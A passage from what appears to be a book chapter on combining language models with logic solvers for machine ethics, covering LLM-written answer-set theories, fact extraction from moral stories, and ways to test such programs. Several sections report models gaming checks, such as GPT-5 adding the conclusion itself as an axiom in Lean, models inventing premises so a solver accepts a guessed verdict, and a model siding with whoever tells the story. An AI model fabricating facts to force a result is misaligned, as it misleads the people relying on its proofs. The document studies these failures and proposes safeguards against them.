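Borroto, Gallagher and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid the hand-written rules in *Question Answering with LLMs and Learning from Answer Sets*. Their system gives each sentence to the open model Llama 3.3 70B, along with worked examples and a list of predicate names it may use. The model translates "Sam moved to the bathroom" into `go_to(sam,bathroom)`, for example, and also writes the mode declarations. If the solver then answers a question wrongly, the rule learner ILASP searches for a rule that yields the correct answer, such as one stating that a person who goes to a room is then in it.

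With 1,000 training examples per task, the system solved 15 of the 20 tasks perfectly without human help. Borroto and colleagues got two more to work by writing a rule for counting the objects someone carries and by simplifying the search for rules about position, which brought the position task to 97.8%.

Three tasks remained unsolved. One had too many candidate rules for ILASP to list. The other two needed several notions that are missing from the stories, such as that someone who receives a gift then has it. The language model could probably have written that rule quickly, but the system never prompted it to. Borroto and colleagues suggest prompting the model for such rules as a next step.

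In *Distilling Answer Set Programming Theories from Large Language Models*, Higuera Ruiz, Hofmarcher and Leoveanu-Condrei (2026) gave models the third job. Each model started with an empty file, 100 training questions about pictures or videos, and access to a solver. It had an hour to write a theory, try it on the training questions and revise it. Higuera Ruiz and colleagues then tested the theory on 200 new questions and repeated the whole procedure three times.

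The questions came from three benchmarks. CLEVR uses computer-drawn shapes, GQA uses real photographs, and CLEVRER uses videos of colliding objects. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers.

| Author of the theory | CLEVR | GQA | CLEVRER |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 77.5 | no published theory |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 98.8 | 95.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100 | 97.5 | 95.3 |
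| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100 | 92.8 | 92.7 |
| GPT-5 | 98.7 | 41.8 | 86.7 |

On photographs, three of the four models beat the experts' theory by at least 15 points. GPT-5 did badly mainly because its theories had no rules for many kinds of question and so gave no answer. Developers have since released stronger models than any of these, so the low scores are weak evidence of what is possible now.

This result is remarkable compared with the about 52 journal pages written on cracking an egg. For GQA, Sonnet's theories averaged 175 rules and Opus's averaged 343, while the hand-written theory had 57. Many of the extra rules are commonsense facts, such as that a laptop is a device and a teddy bear is a toy.

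### What the answer key did

The models had a great deal of help from known answers. Whenever a model tried its theory on a training question, the tool printed the expected answer and whether the theory had produced it. Higuera Ruiz and colleagues also asked some models for a theory in a single reply, without any chance to test it. None of Sonnet's three GQA theories then ran at all, and Opus fell from 97.5% to 46.7%. (GPT-5 was the exception, scoring 50.2% in one reply and 41.8% with an hour of testing.)

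The vocabulary was also fixed. The datasets supplied the facts about each picture and a formal version of each question, so the models never had to interpret the picture or determine which of its features mattered.

Even with this help, a theory can score perfectly and still contain poor axioms. One of Sonnet's GQA theories answered all 200 test questions correctly. It includes these lines, lightly shortened.

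```
indoor_class(window).   indoor_class(door).   outdoor_class(sky).
has_attr(scene_obj,location,indoors)  :- has_attr(O,class,C), indoor_class(C).
has_attr(scene_obj,location,outdoors) :- has_attr(O,class,C), outdoor_class(C).
```

A photograph of a house front under a blue sky contains a window, a door and the sky, so the theory classifies the photograph as both indoors and outdoors. The benchmark would accept this, because it uses brave reasoning for all but yes-or-no questions. But a moral program that derived both "permissible" and "impermissible" for the same act would be useless.

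A theory that Opus wrote for the video questions has a flaw more relevant to ethics. To work out what would happen without a certain object, it drops every later event linked to that object by a chain of collisions. Suppose a red ball brushes a blue one that was already rolling towards a green one. Without the red ball, the blue ball would still hit the green one, but the theory drops that collision. Opus marked the rule as an approximation, and the theory scored 97%. In the trolley cases, though, the counterfactual test for whether a death is a means depends on answering this kind of question correctly.

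A moral dilemma has no agreed answer and no ready-made vocabulary. Easier cases do have agreed answers that can serve as labels. For example, almost everyone agrees that people shouldn't block a neighbour's driveway. A model could revise its theory until it matched those labels, but there are usually many ways to reach the same verdict, and some rely on false facts.

Suppose Marek had parked legally in the street, but the case was still labelled "impermissible" because the labeller had misread it. A model could match the label by adding that a van parked anywhere blocks Dana's driveway. A "permissible" label is even easier to match. The model can leave out any one of several lines, so that the program can't prove the parking impermissible and treats it as permissible through negation as failure. The prompt that Higuera Ruiz and colleagues used forbids hard-coding answers, but adding a false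 domain axiom wouldn't break that rule.

### Do models write axioms to force a result?

*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) looked for this behaviour in 303 ordinary logic problems. Each problem gives some premises in English and a conclusion, and the model has to write axioms and a proof in the proof assistant Lean. Lean checks that the proof follows from the axioms, but not that the axioms match the English.

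When GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the axioms and the proof together, Kim and colleagues found little cheating. In some runs, they gave the models the same problem twice, telling them to prove the answer "true" once and "false" once. Axioms that faithfully represent the problem should allow at most one of the two proofs. Both proofs succeeded for at most 11 problems in each of the two datasets, and this was partly because some problems were faulty. A model told to prove the wrong answer usually reported failure.

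The results changed when the task was split into two steps, one to write the axioms and one to prove the conclusion from them without altering them. GPT-5 still added axioms in the second step in 107 of 909 runs. Kim and colleagues excluded two of these because the problems were faulty, and classified the other 105. In 59, the new axiom was the conclusion itself. In another 17, GPT-5 added commonsense knowledge that the premises didn't state, in 13 it added something with no basis, and in 12 it made the axioms contradictory, which lets a prover derive anything.

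A program can easily find these additions by comparing the axioms before and after. DeepSeek-R1 rarely changed anything in the second step, and its mistakes were harder to spot because it had mistranslated premises at the start. In one problem about "a design by Max", it wrote that Max adores the design. The change appears in its reasoning trace, but the language model that Kim and colleagues used as a judge did not flag it.

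Comparing axioms before and after has a further weakness for moral stories, because they are incomplete on purpose and the model has to add something. Kim and colleagues could count added commonsense as unfaithful because their problems were supposed to be complete. In Marek's story, a check that flags every addition would flag the rule that a van blocks a driveway along with any false rules.

### Systems for moral cases

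A few systems already combine a language model with a solver to handle moral material. They use logics other than ASP, but the same question arises about where the facts come from.

*Enhancing Ethical Explanations of Large Language Models through Iterative Symbolic Refinement* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2024) describes Logic-Explainer, which combines GPT-3.5 with a solver for the logic-programming language Prolog. Given a statement such as "I crushed the frog", Logic-Explainer has to explain which moral norm the act violates. GPT-3.5 guesses the norm and writes supporting facts. If the solver can't prove the guessed violation from these facts, GPT-3.5 adds more facts to support the guess, revises the guess, and the process repeats.

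```
violates_care(X,Y) :- physical_harm(X), animal(Y).   % supplied in advance
compression(X)     :- crush(X).                      % written by the model
pushing_force(X)   :- compression(X).                % written by the model
animal(Y)          :- frog(Y).                       % written by the model
```

The solver connects a pushing force to physical harm without a rule linking them, because it treats two predicates as the same if their names are similar enough in meaning. It rates this pair at 0.823, above the threshold of 0.5. By the same reasoning, someone who nudged a dog off a sofa would also violate the norm of care. Replacing the names with meaningless codes, as McDermott suggested, would make this proof fail.

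Quan and colleagues call an explanation valid if the solver proves the same violation that the model guessed. Their results show that being valid in this sense is far from being correct. The second row of the table gives an F1 score, a measure of accuracy out of 100, for naming the violation that human annotators chose.

| | Easy cases: first attempt | after three revisions | Hard cases: first attempt | after three revisions |
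|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid explanations (%) | 40.4 | 65.1 | 31.7 | 55.2 |
| Naming the right violation (F1) | 52.8 | 57.6 | 58.3 | 58.6 |

On the hard cases, the share of valid explanations rose by more than 23 points, while accuracy hardly changed. People scored 85.1 on the easy cases and 83.4 on the hard ones.

One published example suggests why. The model predicted that the statement "I left from the prison without checking out" violates the norm of authority. The solver found no proof, so the model added the premise that leaving a prison without permission is disobedience towards the guards. The explanation then counted as valid. But nothing in the statement indicates that the speaker was a prisoner, and a plumber who forgot to sign out after a repair would get the same explanation.

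Quan and colleagues also published 311 explained statements for other researchers to use. For these, they gave the model the violation that people had chosen and had it revise its facts until the solver could prove that violation. This worked for 247 statements, and people added sentences to the other 64 until those passed too. Human reviewers looked at a sample of the failed explanations and judged that most lacked a plausible premise. The evaluation did not include a similar review of whether the facts in the successful explanations were true.

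The more recent *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (Farjami, Redondi and Valentino, 2026) tested GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model on 103 cases, 47 of them with reasoning typical of bioethics. Each case comes with its verdict, stated explicitly as a conclusion, and a short explanation. The model translates all of this for the theorem prover Isabelle and, if the proof fails, revises the explanation up to three times. The best combination, GPT-4o with a standard logic of obligation, produced a proof in 77.67% of cases.

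In the main example, a patient confused by fever refuses a simple life-saving treatment, and the conclusion is that you ought to give it. Under one of the logics, GPT-4o completed the argument by adding that when a refusal is not autonomous, the obligation to promote wellbeing takes precedence. Many doctors would agree, but this is an ethical rule rather than a fact, and the model added it because it was needed to prove a conclusion the model had been given.

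Isabelle checks that the premises don't contradict each other. Farjami and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't evaluated whether the additions are the ones people would find most natural. Kim and colleagues' two-way test would be useful here, because if the system could also complete an argument for withholding the treatment, a finished proof would be little reason to believe either conclusion.

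In a third project, *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) use the solver for a narrower purpose. They wanted real dilemmas for training a model in moral argument, so they had Gemma-4 31B extract them from classic literature. For each dilemma, Gemma wrote a premise and two duties as logical formulas. The constraint solver Z3 then checked whether the premise was compatible with either duty alone but not with both together. Of 185 candidates, 156 passed.

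This check filters out encodings in which the two duties don't clash, but it can't detect a clash that exists only in the encoding. In *Les Misérables*, Jean Valjean must either reveal his identity to save a stranger accused in his place, or keep his secret and go on helping the town that depends on him. If a model writes into P that he can't do both, the dilemma passes. Z3 checks only the formulas, so it can't determine whether, in the novel, he could have found someone to run his factory first.

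Each of the three solvers tested whether the extracted facts stood in the right logical relation to a verdict, a guess or a pair of duties, but none tested the facts against anything outside the program.

### Marek's version and Dana's version

People rarely tell moral stories neutrally. Marek might say he left his van outside the neighbours' house for a couple of hours. His neighbour Dana might say he dumped it across her driveway and swanned off to the cinema. A model translating Marek's version could reasonably write `park(marek,street)`, which leaves the driveway clear and nobody stranded, so the solver finds the parking permissible. The same rules forbid it when the facts come from Dana's version.

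Recent studies of moral judgement suggest this risk is real, although they measured models' verdicts, not the facts they extract. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues tested a small Gemma model on advice posts, giving it the same conflict from each side. In 45.3% of cases, it sided with whoever was telling the story. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) cites a finding by Shaw and colleagues that incidental emotional context shifted models' judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases.

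Zhu and Lazar's results show that the wording of the request also matters. They used dilemmas for which philosophers had listed what a good analysis should consider. GPT-5.4 covered 68.2% of the philosophers' points, weighted by importance, when it wrote an ordinary analysis, and 88.0% when it had to write its own list for the same cases. For the much smaller LLaMA 3.1 8B, the figures were 53.5% and 86.2%.

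This suggests asking a model to list everything that could matter before it writes any facts. Such a list might have included the fact that somebody owns the water, which the sluice program leaves out.

### Checking the facts

The obvious safeguard is for a person to compare each fact with the story. A careful reader would notice that a design by Max had become a design he adores. The reader should preferably not see the verdict, since people can also be tempted to accept facts that support the conclusion they want. Checking every line is practical for the dozen lines about Marek's van but much less so for the 343 rules of an Opus theory.

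Another safeguard is to repeat the extraction with a different model, or with the story told differently, and see whether the results agree. Data from Kim and colleagues give some idea of how well this might work. GPT-5 fabricated axioms for 88 problems. In 73 it did so in only some of the three runs, so comparing the runs would have exposed the fabrication. In the other 15 it did so in all three, so the runs would have agreed.

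A model's answers can also become more consistent without becoming more accurate. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained the small Gemma model by rewarding good arguments. Swapping the order of the options reversed its verdict in 14.3% of ambiguous cases before the training and 6.6% after. But its accuracy at identifying the morals of fables fell from 56.5% to 53.4%, and it accepted the user's framing of a problem more often.

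Asking the model to justify its facts is probably an even weaker check. Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, gave 13 models six dilemmas and found nearly the same lofty style of reasoning in all of them. Some models gave reasons that didn't fit their choices.

Testing the facts separately from the verdict seems more promising. The bAbI questions test facts about simple stories, such as where Daniel is, which anyone can answer without a moral theory. A tester could likewise query the program about a moral story, for example whether the driveway is blocked at moment 1. Davis recommended testing variants of tying up a plant, and this test should also include variants, such as one with the van moved to the next street. The tester should withhold all these questions from the model that writes the program, which could otherwise fit its facts to them too.

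The three safeguards catch different mistakes, as we can see by putting four of them into the program about Marek.

| Mistake | Reading each line | Comparing both versions of the story | Asking whether the driveway is blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The van is in the street | caught, if the reader has the full story | caught, if Dana's version puts it in the driveway | caught |
| No rule that a parked van blocks a driveway | easy to miss | missed, if both programs lack the rule | caught |
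| A rule that parking anywhere blocks every driveway | caught | missed, if both programs contain it | missed, unless the tester also moves the van |
| No fact about what Marek knew | easy to miss | caught only if one version mentions it | missed |

Someone could catch the last mistake by asking the program what Marek knew, but would first have to think of the question.

Legal researchers have gone further in separating the jobs. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) describes a system that translates tax cases into Prolog. In one version, the system is given correct encodings of the statutes, so the model only has to extract the facts of each case. If the program doesn't run properly within ten seconds, the system counts as declining to answer. *DeonticBench* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about rules, includes a reference Prolog program for every case.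 A tester could use these programs to check a model's facts even when its final answer is right.

Ethics has no statute book to encode, so researchers could test a language model on the published programs for the trolley and medical cases instead. They would give the model the English story and the list of predicates, then compare its facts with the hand-written ones. This would also help check the hand-written facts. For example, a model might well have flagged that the 2015 trolley program uses two different names for the train's run.

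### Why keep the solver?

A model that can write the facts of a story can usually judge the case too. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) gave eight models the trolley cases directly, without hand-written facts such as numbered sections of track. Seven chose to throw the switch and one declined to choose. Six rejected pushing the man, one declined to choose, and Gemini chose to push him. GPT-5 rejected the push as direct intentional killing, an objection similar to that of the doctrine of double effect.

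The solver therefore adds little for a single familiar case. It adds even less if the model chooses a verdict first and then writes facts to support it, because the proof only makes the verdict look more rigorous than it is.

The solver is more useful when the facts and the ethical rule come from different sources. It derives the same verdict from the same facts and rules, regardless of the order of the options or who tells the story. Marek and Dana could also trace their disagreement to a single line about where he parked.

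This combination probably suits the care home better than a trolley dilemma. Suppose an old note in Ines's file records that she came out in hives after eating the satay. A language model could read every such note and, from this one, propose `allergic(ines,peanut)`. A nurse would check the proposal, and might point out that the sauce also contained sesame and order a test. Once the nurse confirmed the fact, the solver could apply the same hand-written rule to every dish with a complete ingredient list.

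## What does a correct verdict on a small story show?

Researchers usually publish an ethics program together with a story on which it gives the expected verdict. To find how often they test their programs further, *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 49 papers describing 48 machines and classified each paper by how the work was evaluated. The totals below are a count of the entries in the survey's table, which has 50 because one paper appears twice.

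| Evaluation | Entries |
|---|---|
| None | 11 |
| Example scenarios only | 11 |
| "Face validity", meaning that a few results look reasonable | 3 |
| Test against the law or the judgement of experts or laypeople | 15 |
| Proof | 9 |
| Both a test and a proof | 1 |

Some evaluation was reported for 39 entries, but 11 of those were evaluated only on example cases. Half of all the entries had no evaluation or an informal one, though Tolmeijer and colleagues put the share at "over half".

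The 2017 medical framework is in the second row, and the first trolley program from Lisbon is in the third. MedEthEx and GenEth count as tested because the Andersons compared them with ethicists. Ganascia's 2007 programs count as proved. That label is generous, because a solver derives only what follows from the rules, so every run of a logic program is a proof in that sense. Ganascia's listing with the misprinted `not` would be equally well proved, even though the narrator lies in it. Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that this kind of evaluation assumes a correct specification that people widely accept, and that a consistent system still needs testing on different cases.

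They also found that only 27% of the machines processed their input automatically. For the rest, a person had to prepare each case, so the test results depended on that person's work as well as on the program.

The newer survey by Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Machine Ethics*, describes much the same situation. There is still no standard measure, and many researchers set their own criteria and run experiments on scenarios they designed themselves. The survey is meant to be representative rather than complete, so it can't show whether the proportions have changed. Research on language models has a similar problem. According to *Literary Narrative as Moral Probe* (2026), Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar reviewed 69 papers and found that most relied on ready-made scenarios that highlight the morally relevant features.

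"Correct" can also mean either that a verdict follows from the system's chosen principle or that it matches people's judgment. Zhong and colleagues treat these as separate questions, and the answers can differ, as they do for the looped trolley track. Under the 2015 version of double effect, the agent may not divert the trolley, but a small majority of people in one study thought diverting it was permissible.

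### What one story can prove

An answer set for one story proves that a program's rules can all hold together in that story, but not that they can in others. The 2015 trolley program, for example, has an answer set for the ordinary tracks but none for the looped track.

A single story can also prove that the encodings of two principles are not equivalent. In the medical case, with helpfulness as the only value, act utilitarianism permits gamma and double effect forbids it.

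Writing a story in logic can reveal an assumption, too. In the push, the good effect is a collision that never happens, and a program that records only what events cause cannot represent it. Berreby and colleagues concluded that they had to define prevention separately from causation. They then wrote the doctrine's condition about means as four rules, because the action can cause or prevent the first event, which can cause or prevent the second.

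Singh similarly discovered that her axiom for Kant's test was inconsistent when it covered empty maxims, such as the one about breakfast. She found no discussion of this problem in the philosophical literature. The problem was real, although her repair had its own flaw.

A correct verdict on one story doesn't show that a program will judge the next one correctly. *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues, 2022) describes a fault that the standard trolley story can't expose. A program can compare the start of the story with the end and attribute every difference to the agent's action. This works as long as nobody else does anything. But if a hitman shoots one of the people before the trolley changes track, the program attributes that death to the person at the switch.

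### When the programmer knows the answer

Suppose a programmer is encoding the switch and push cases, and knows that double effect permits the first and forbids the second. Her first draft permits both. She finds that her code lets the train keep running after it hits the onlooker, corrects this, and stops revising once the program gives both verdicts correctly.

This is ordinary debugging, and every correction may be true. But she would have kept correcting facts until the verdicts matched, so the match is weak evidence for her ethical rule. If five of her facts could each reasonably go either way, there are 2⁵ = 32 versions of the program. Even if coin tosses decided their verdicts on the two stories, about eight would give the expected pair.

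Correct verdicts are strong evidence that a program is good only if a good program is much more likely to produce them than a poor one. When the programmer revises the program until its verdicts match the expected ones, a match is nearly certain whether the program is good or poor. A stranger could instead try the finished program on ten new stories. If a good program judges each story correctly 95% of the time and a poor one 70% of the time, their chances of a perfect score are about 60% and 3%, so a perfect score is about 21 times more likely from the good program.

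An expected verdict also gives the programmer no reason to look for mistakes. Singh's proof that lying is prohibited reached the conclusion she wanted, although it didn't use the definition of a lie. The printed trolley program would permit the switch even in the version where a missing fact lets the train kill all six people.

Debugging also can't reveal a consideration the programmer never thought of, because it will be missing from both the program and the test stories. Someone who forgets that the water in the sluice might belong to a village downstream is unlikely to write a test story about stolen water.

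### A theorem about causes

Some results cover every story a programmer could write in a given language. Sarmiento and colleagues prove one such result about an answer set program that identifies causes. The program uses the NESS test from tort law, under which a condition is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of actual conditions that were together sufficient for the outcome.

In their example, a village draws its drinking water from a river below a lake. A factory making loudspeakers discharges enough waste into the lake to shut down the village's water plant. A few hours later, a factory making life-saving medicines discharges the same amount because the plant that treats its waste is out of order. Either discharge alone would have shut down the water plant, so on a simple counterfactual test neither factory caused the loss of water. On the NESS test, the loudspeaker factory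 caused it, because its waste did the damage first. If both factories start discharging at the same time, both count as causes on the NESS test.

The theorems apply to every "context", "scenario", event e and condition c. The context lists the possible events with their preconditions and effects, the initial facts, and which events take priority. The scenario lists which actions agents perform and when.

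```
the program derives that e caused c
    if and only if
e is a NESS cause of c in the supplied context and scenario
```

The "only if" half is soundness, meaning the program reports only causes that meet the definition, and the "if" half is completeness, meaning it reports all of them. Three theorems cover direct causes of a condition, causes that work through a chain of events, and causes of one event triggering another. They require c to be neither always true nor always false, and to be in a standard form, as a list of alternatives with none redundant.

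This rules out a whole class of programming mistakes, which no number of examples could do. But the guarantee is relative to the context that someone supplied. It does not cover, for example, a case where both factories start at once and the programmer has forgotten to record that the treatment plant is out of order.

| Recorded about the treatment plant | Factories that the program derives as causes |
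|---|---|
| It is out of order | both |
| Nothing | the loudspeaker factory |

The theorem holds in both rows. In the second row, the program treats the unmentioned fault as absent, and in the world as described, the loudspeaker factory is the only one that caused the loss. The theorem would also hold for the 2015 trolley program despite its mismatched names, because the priority of a collision over a running train is part of the context.

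The theorem also doesn't show that the definition is right. In another example from Sarmiento and colleagues, a person is strapped into an electric circuit with a power source and three parallel switches, the first of which starts out closed. Someone opens the first switch at the same moment as someone else closes the second. Then two other people close the third switch and the power source, and the person gets a shock. Their definition counts the closing of the second switch, the third switch and the power source as causes. An earlier definition by Batusov and Soutchanski also counts the fact that the first switch started out closed, although that switch was open by the time of the shock. A programmer could prove an implementation of either definition sound and complete.

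The theorems don't cover permissibility. Sarmiento and colleagues wanted the causal part to be purely factual, and an ethical rule then has to use its output. Other researchers have proved properties of the choice itself. Zhong and colleagues describe a robot, programmed by Louise Dennis and colleagues, that has to keep people from falling into a hole. In the tested scenarios, if the robot predicts that the human will be in the hole after the action it selects, it predicts the same for every other action. This guarantee is useful, but it depends on the robot's predictions.

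### Eight tests without a story

Singh also tested general properties. She wrote eight tests for her version of Kant's test and applied them to two other systems. One was the underlying logic of obligation without any Kantian axiom, which served as a control. The other was the philosopher Moshe Kroy's 1976 formalization, which Singh implemented in Isabelle.

| Property | Base logic | Kroy | Singh |
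|---|---|---|---|
| Kant's test adds something to the base logic | no | yes | yes |
| An obligation for one person is an obligation for all | no | yes | yes |
| Obligations never contradict each other | no | no | yes |
| Being obliged to do A and B is the same as being obliged to do each | no | no | yes |
| Acts that not everyone could do are prohibited | no | no | yes |
| The system judges maxims, not bare acts | no | no | yes |
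| It can prohibit acts that depend on a convention, such as promising falsely | no | no | yes |
| It can prohibit natural acts, such as violence | no | no | yes |

The scores are 0, 2 and 8. A property like the third covers every obligation the logic can express, so satisfying it shows more than any number of stories in which two obligations happen not to clash.

Singh checked her formalization against the tests while developing it, which makes the perfect score less impressive. The properties also overlap. She proves that any system built on this logic that has the fourth property also has the third. If a person were obliged both to do A and not to do A, the fourth property would oblige them to do both at once, but the logic allows no obligation to do the impossible.

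The list also has no test that requires the system not to prohibit a harmless maxim, though three of its tests require it to prohibit something. Singh's axiom prohibits every well-formed maxim, and a ninth test, that at least one is not prohibited, would have exposed this flaw.

Programmers could write similar tests for the Paris programs. The ones below would have caught faults described earlier.

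| Property | Fault it would expose |
|---|---|
| Adding a wish to kill never makes an act permissible | the poisoning that `kant` permits |
| Adding a patient whom the drug doesn't affect never makes it impermissible | the drug that `kant` forbids because one patient stays ill |
| Correcting who is still ill after death changes no verdict | the killings that count as cures |

Evaluators can use these tests without knowing the right verdict on any story, as long as they know how two verdicts should be related. This fits a proposal for testing language models. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) argue that reasonable people disagree too much for tests to rely on one true answer, and that evaluators should look at consistency and the quality of reasoning instead.

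Choosing the properties still takes moral judgement. Someone who thinks a doctor's motives are irrelevant would accept the first property, but someone who thinks an honest murderer is better than a hypocritical one might not.

### Are small stories too simple?

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus raised a general objection to simplified cases in the 1970s. AI researchers had built "micro-worlds", small artificial settings in which a program could seem to understand what it was doing. In the best known, Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU moved simulated blocks around a table in response to typed English. Researchers hoped to enlarge or combine these settings until they covered everyday life.

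Dreyfus replied that a micro-world is not a small piece of the everyday world. When people speak of the world of business or the theatre, they rely on everything else they know about human life, and a program about blocks has no such knowledge. He cited Herbert Simon's observation about ownership in SHRDLU. The program answered questions about which blocks it owned by checking for a tag, and nothing in it connected owning a block with buying it, giving it away or having it stolen. The predicate `owner(X,P)` in the rule against stealing water has the same limitation.

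Dreyfus's broader pessimism about AI now looks mistaken, since language models can discuss almost any everyday situation. But they learned to do this from text about the whole of ordinary life, not by joining micro-worlds together. Their success therefore gives no reason to think that a program for one trolley story is the first step towards a program for a hospital.

People usually defend simple cases by comparing them to controlled experiments. To find out whether it matters that a death is a means rather than a side effect, a philosopher has to hold everything else fixed, just as a physicist measuring the effect of gravity removes as much friction as possible. This is possible with two simple stories that differ in one feature, but almost never with realistic ones. In the looped track case, for example, a single line turns a side effect into a means, so anyone who disagrees with the changed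 verdict knows exactly what to dispute.

This seems right about what the stories were designed for. Sarmiento and colleagues accept that thought experiments help to explain why people judge similar cases differently. But they object that the stories have few factors, certain outcomes and very few actions, and that this has hidden how hard it is to describe a real problem. In their example of compulsory vaccination, the moral question changes if many people are allergic to the vaccine, and changes again if most of those people belong to one ethnic group. A program's verdict on a small story can be sound without showing that the program is fit for real use.

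#### The additive fallacy

Even a well-controlled contrast may not carry over to other cases. In a pair of stories by James Rachels, one man drowns his young cousin in the bath for an inheritance, while another finds his cousin drowning and lets him die for the same reason. The two men seem equally bad, and Rachels concluded that the difference between killing and letting die doesn't matter in itself.

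In *The Additive Fallacy* (1988), Shelly Kagan objected to this kind of inference, which assumes that each factor adds the same amount to the moral total whatever the other factors are. If the factors interact instead, one that makes no difference in one pair of cases can still matter in another. In one of Kagan's examples, pushing an attacker into a pit in self-defence may be no worse than letting the attacker walk into it, even if killing is usually worse than letting die.

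In a simple model, the wrongness of an act is k × h, where k is 2 for killing and 1 for letting die, and h measures the victim's claim to be spared. For an innocent victim with h = 10, the scores are 20 and 10. For an attacker with h = 0, both are 0. A philosopher who looked only at attackers would conclude that the difference between killing and letting die was irrelevant.

People's judgements show an interaction of this kind too, since personal force affected them only when the harm was a means.

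Someone who tests a program by changing one fact at a time can make the same mistake. In the curry program, the fact that satay contains peanuts made no difference by itself, but the peanuts did matter. With ten yes-or-no facts, there are 10 ways to change one and 45 ways to change two. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations in all, which is too many for a person to judge, but a solver can check them quickly.

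### Generating dilemmas

In 2015, Berreby and colleagues wrote that they were working on a way to generate new dilemmas from their trolley model, to test double effect on "numerous and novel variations". They also considered collecting new data on what people think of these dilemmas. The paper doesn't include a generator, but a basic one is easy to write in ASP.

```
place(main(2)).  place(main(4)).  place(side(3)).  place(bridge).
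1 { initially(on(G,B)) : place(B) } 1  :- group(G).
1 { nb_persons(G,N) : N = 1..5 } 1     :- group(G).
{ looped }.
effect(run(train,side(3)), on(train,main(4))) :- looped.
```

The second line puts each group in exactly one place, the third gives it between one and five members, and the fourth leaves open whether the side track loops back. With three groups, there are 4³ × 5³ × 2 = 16,000 starting situations. A programmer could add a constraint that keeps only the situations in which two principles conflict, or search for those in which the program forbids every action. The second search would have found the looped track without anyone having to think of it.

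The generator produces stories without the correct verdicts for them, so it works best with property tests such as those above. It also only recombines elements the programmer put in, so none of the 16,000 situations contains a trapdoor, a hitman or a track that somebody owns.

### A test written by other people

To test a program on features its programmer didn't foresee, someone else has to write the stories, and the programmer must not be able to adjust the program after reading them. It also helps to have several people encode each story separately, because one person's encoding can't show how much of a verdict comes from the translation. Wright's four translations of "unless" gave four different results for the same two laws.

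The following plan for a care-home robot combines these ideas. It is an illustration, and all its numbers are invented.

1. The programmers deposit a final copy of everything except the scenario facts, with a list of the predicates and a sentence explaining each one.
2. Ten nurses, residents and relatives who have never seen the program each write four short stories about decisions the robot might face. They then write a second version of each story with one fact changed. This gives 40 pairs.
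3. Seven other people judge all 80 stories. The organizers keep the pairs in which at least six of the seven agree about both versions. Suppose that 30 pairs remain, and that the verdict changes within 20 of them.
4. Three encoders separately translate the 60 remaining stories into scenario facts. They don't know the panel's verdicts and can't run the solver. If the predicates can't express something that seems important, they say so.
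5. The organizers run the solver on the 180 encodings and publish every result, along with the ten pairs they dropped. A story that the encoders couldn't express counts as a failure.

At 20 minutes per encoding, each encoder would need 20 hours.

The score should count pairs, not single stories. In the 20 pairs where the correct verdict changes, a program that permits everything gets half the stories right but none of the pairs. The other ten pairs test for the opposite fault, changing the verdict because of a detail that shouldn't matter, such as the colour of a plate.

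With three encoders, the organizers can also see where a failure probably comes from.

| Results for one story | Where to look first |
|---|---|
| All three encodings give the same wrong verdict | the ethical rule or the domain axioms |
| The encodings give different verdicts | the wording of the story or the meaning of a predicate |
| The encoders can't express the story | the list of predicates |

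The first row is not conclusive, because three encoders with the same training might all leave out the same fact. It would be better to choose people with different backgrounds, or to have a language model produce one of the encodings.

If the program judged all 30 pairs correctly, the organizers could be about 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 10% of such pairs. The calculation and its assumptions are the same as for learned rules. To lower that limit to 1%, the program would have to judge 299 pairs without an error. The sample is also biased towards easy cases, because the organizers dropped the pairs on which the panel disagreed.

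The stories can test the program only once. After the programmers have used the failures to repair it, they know the expected verdicts, so the next version needs new stories from new writers.
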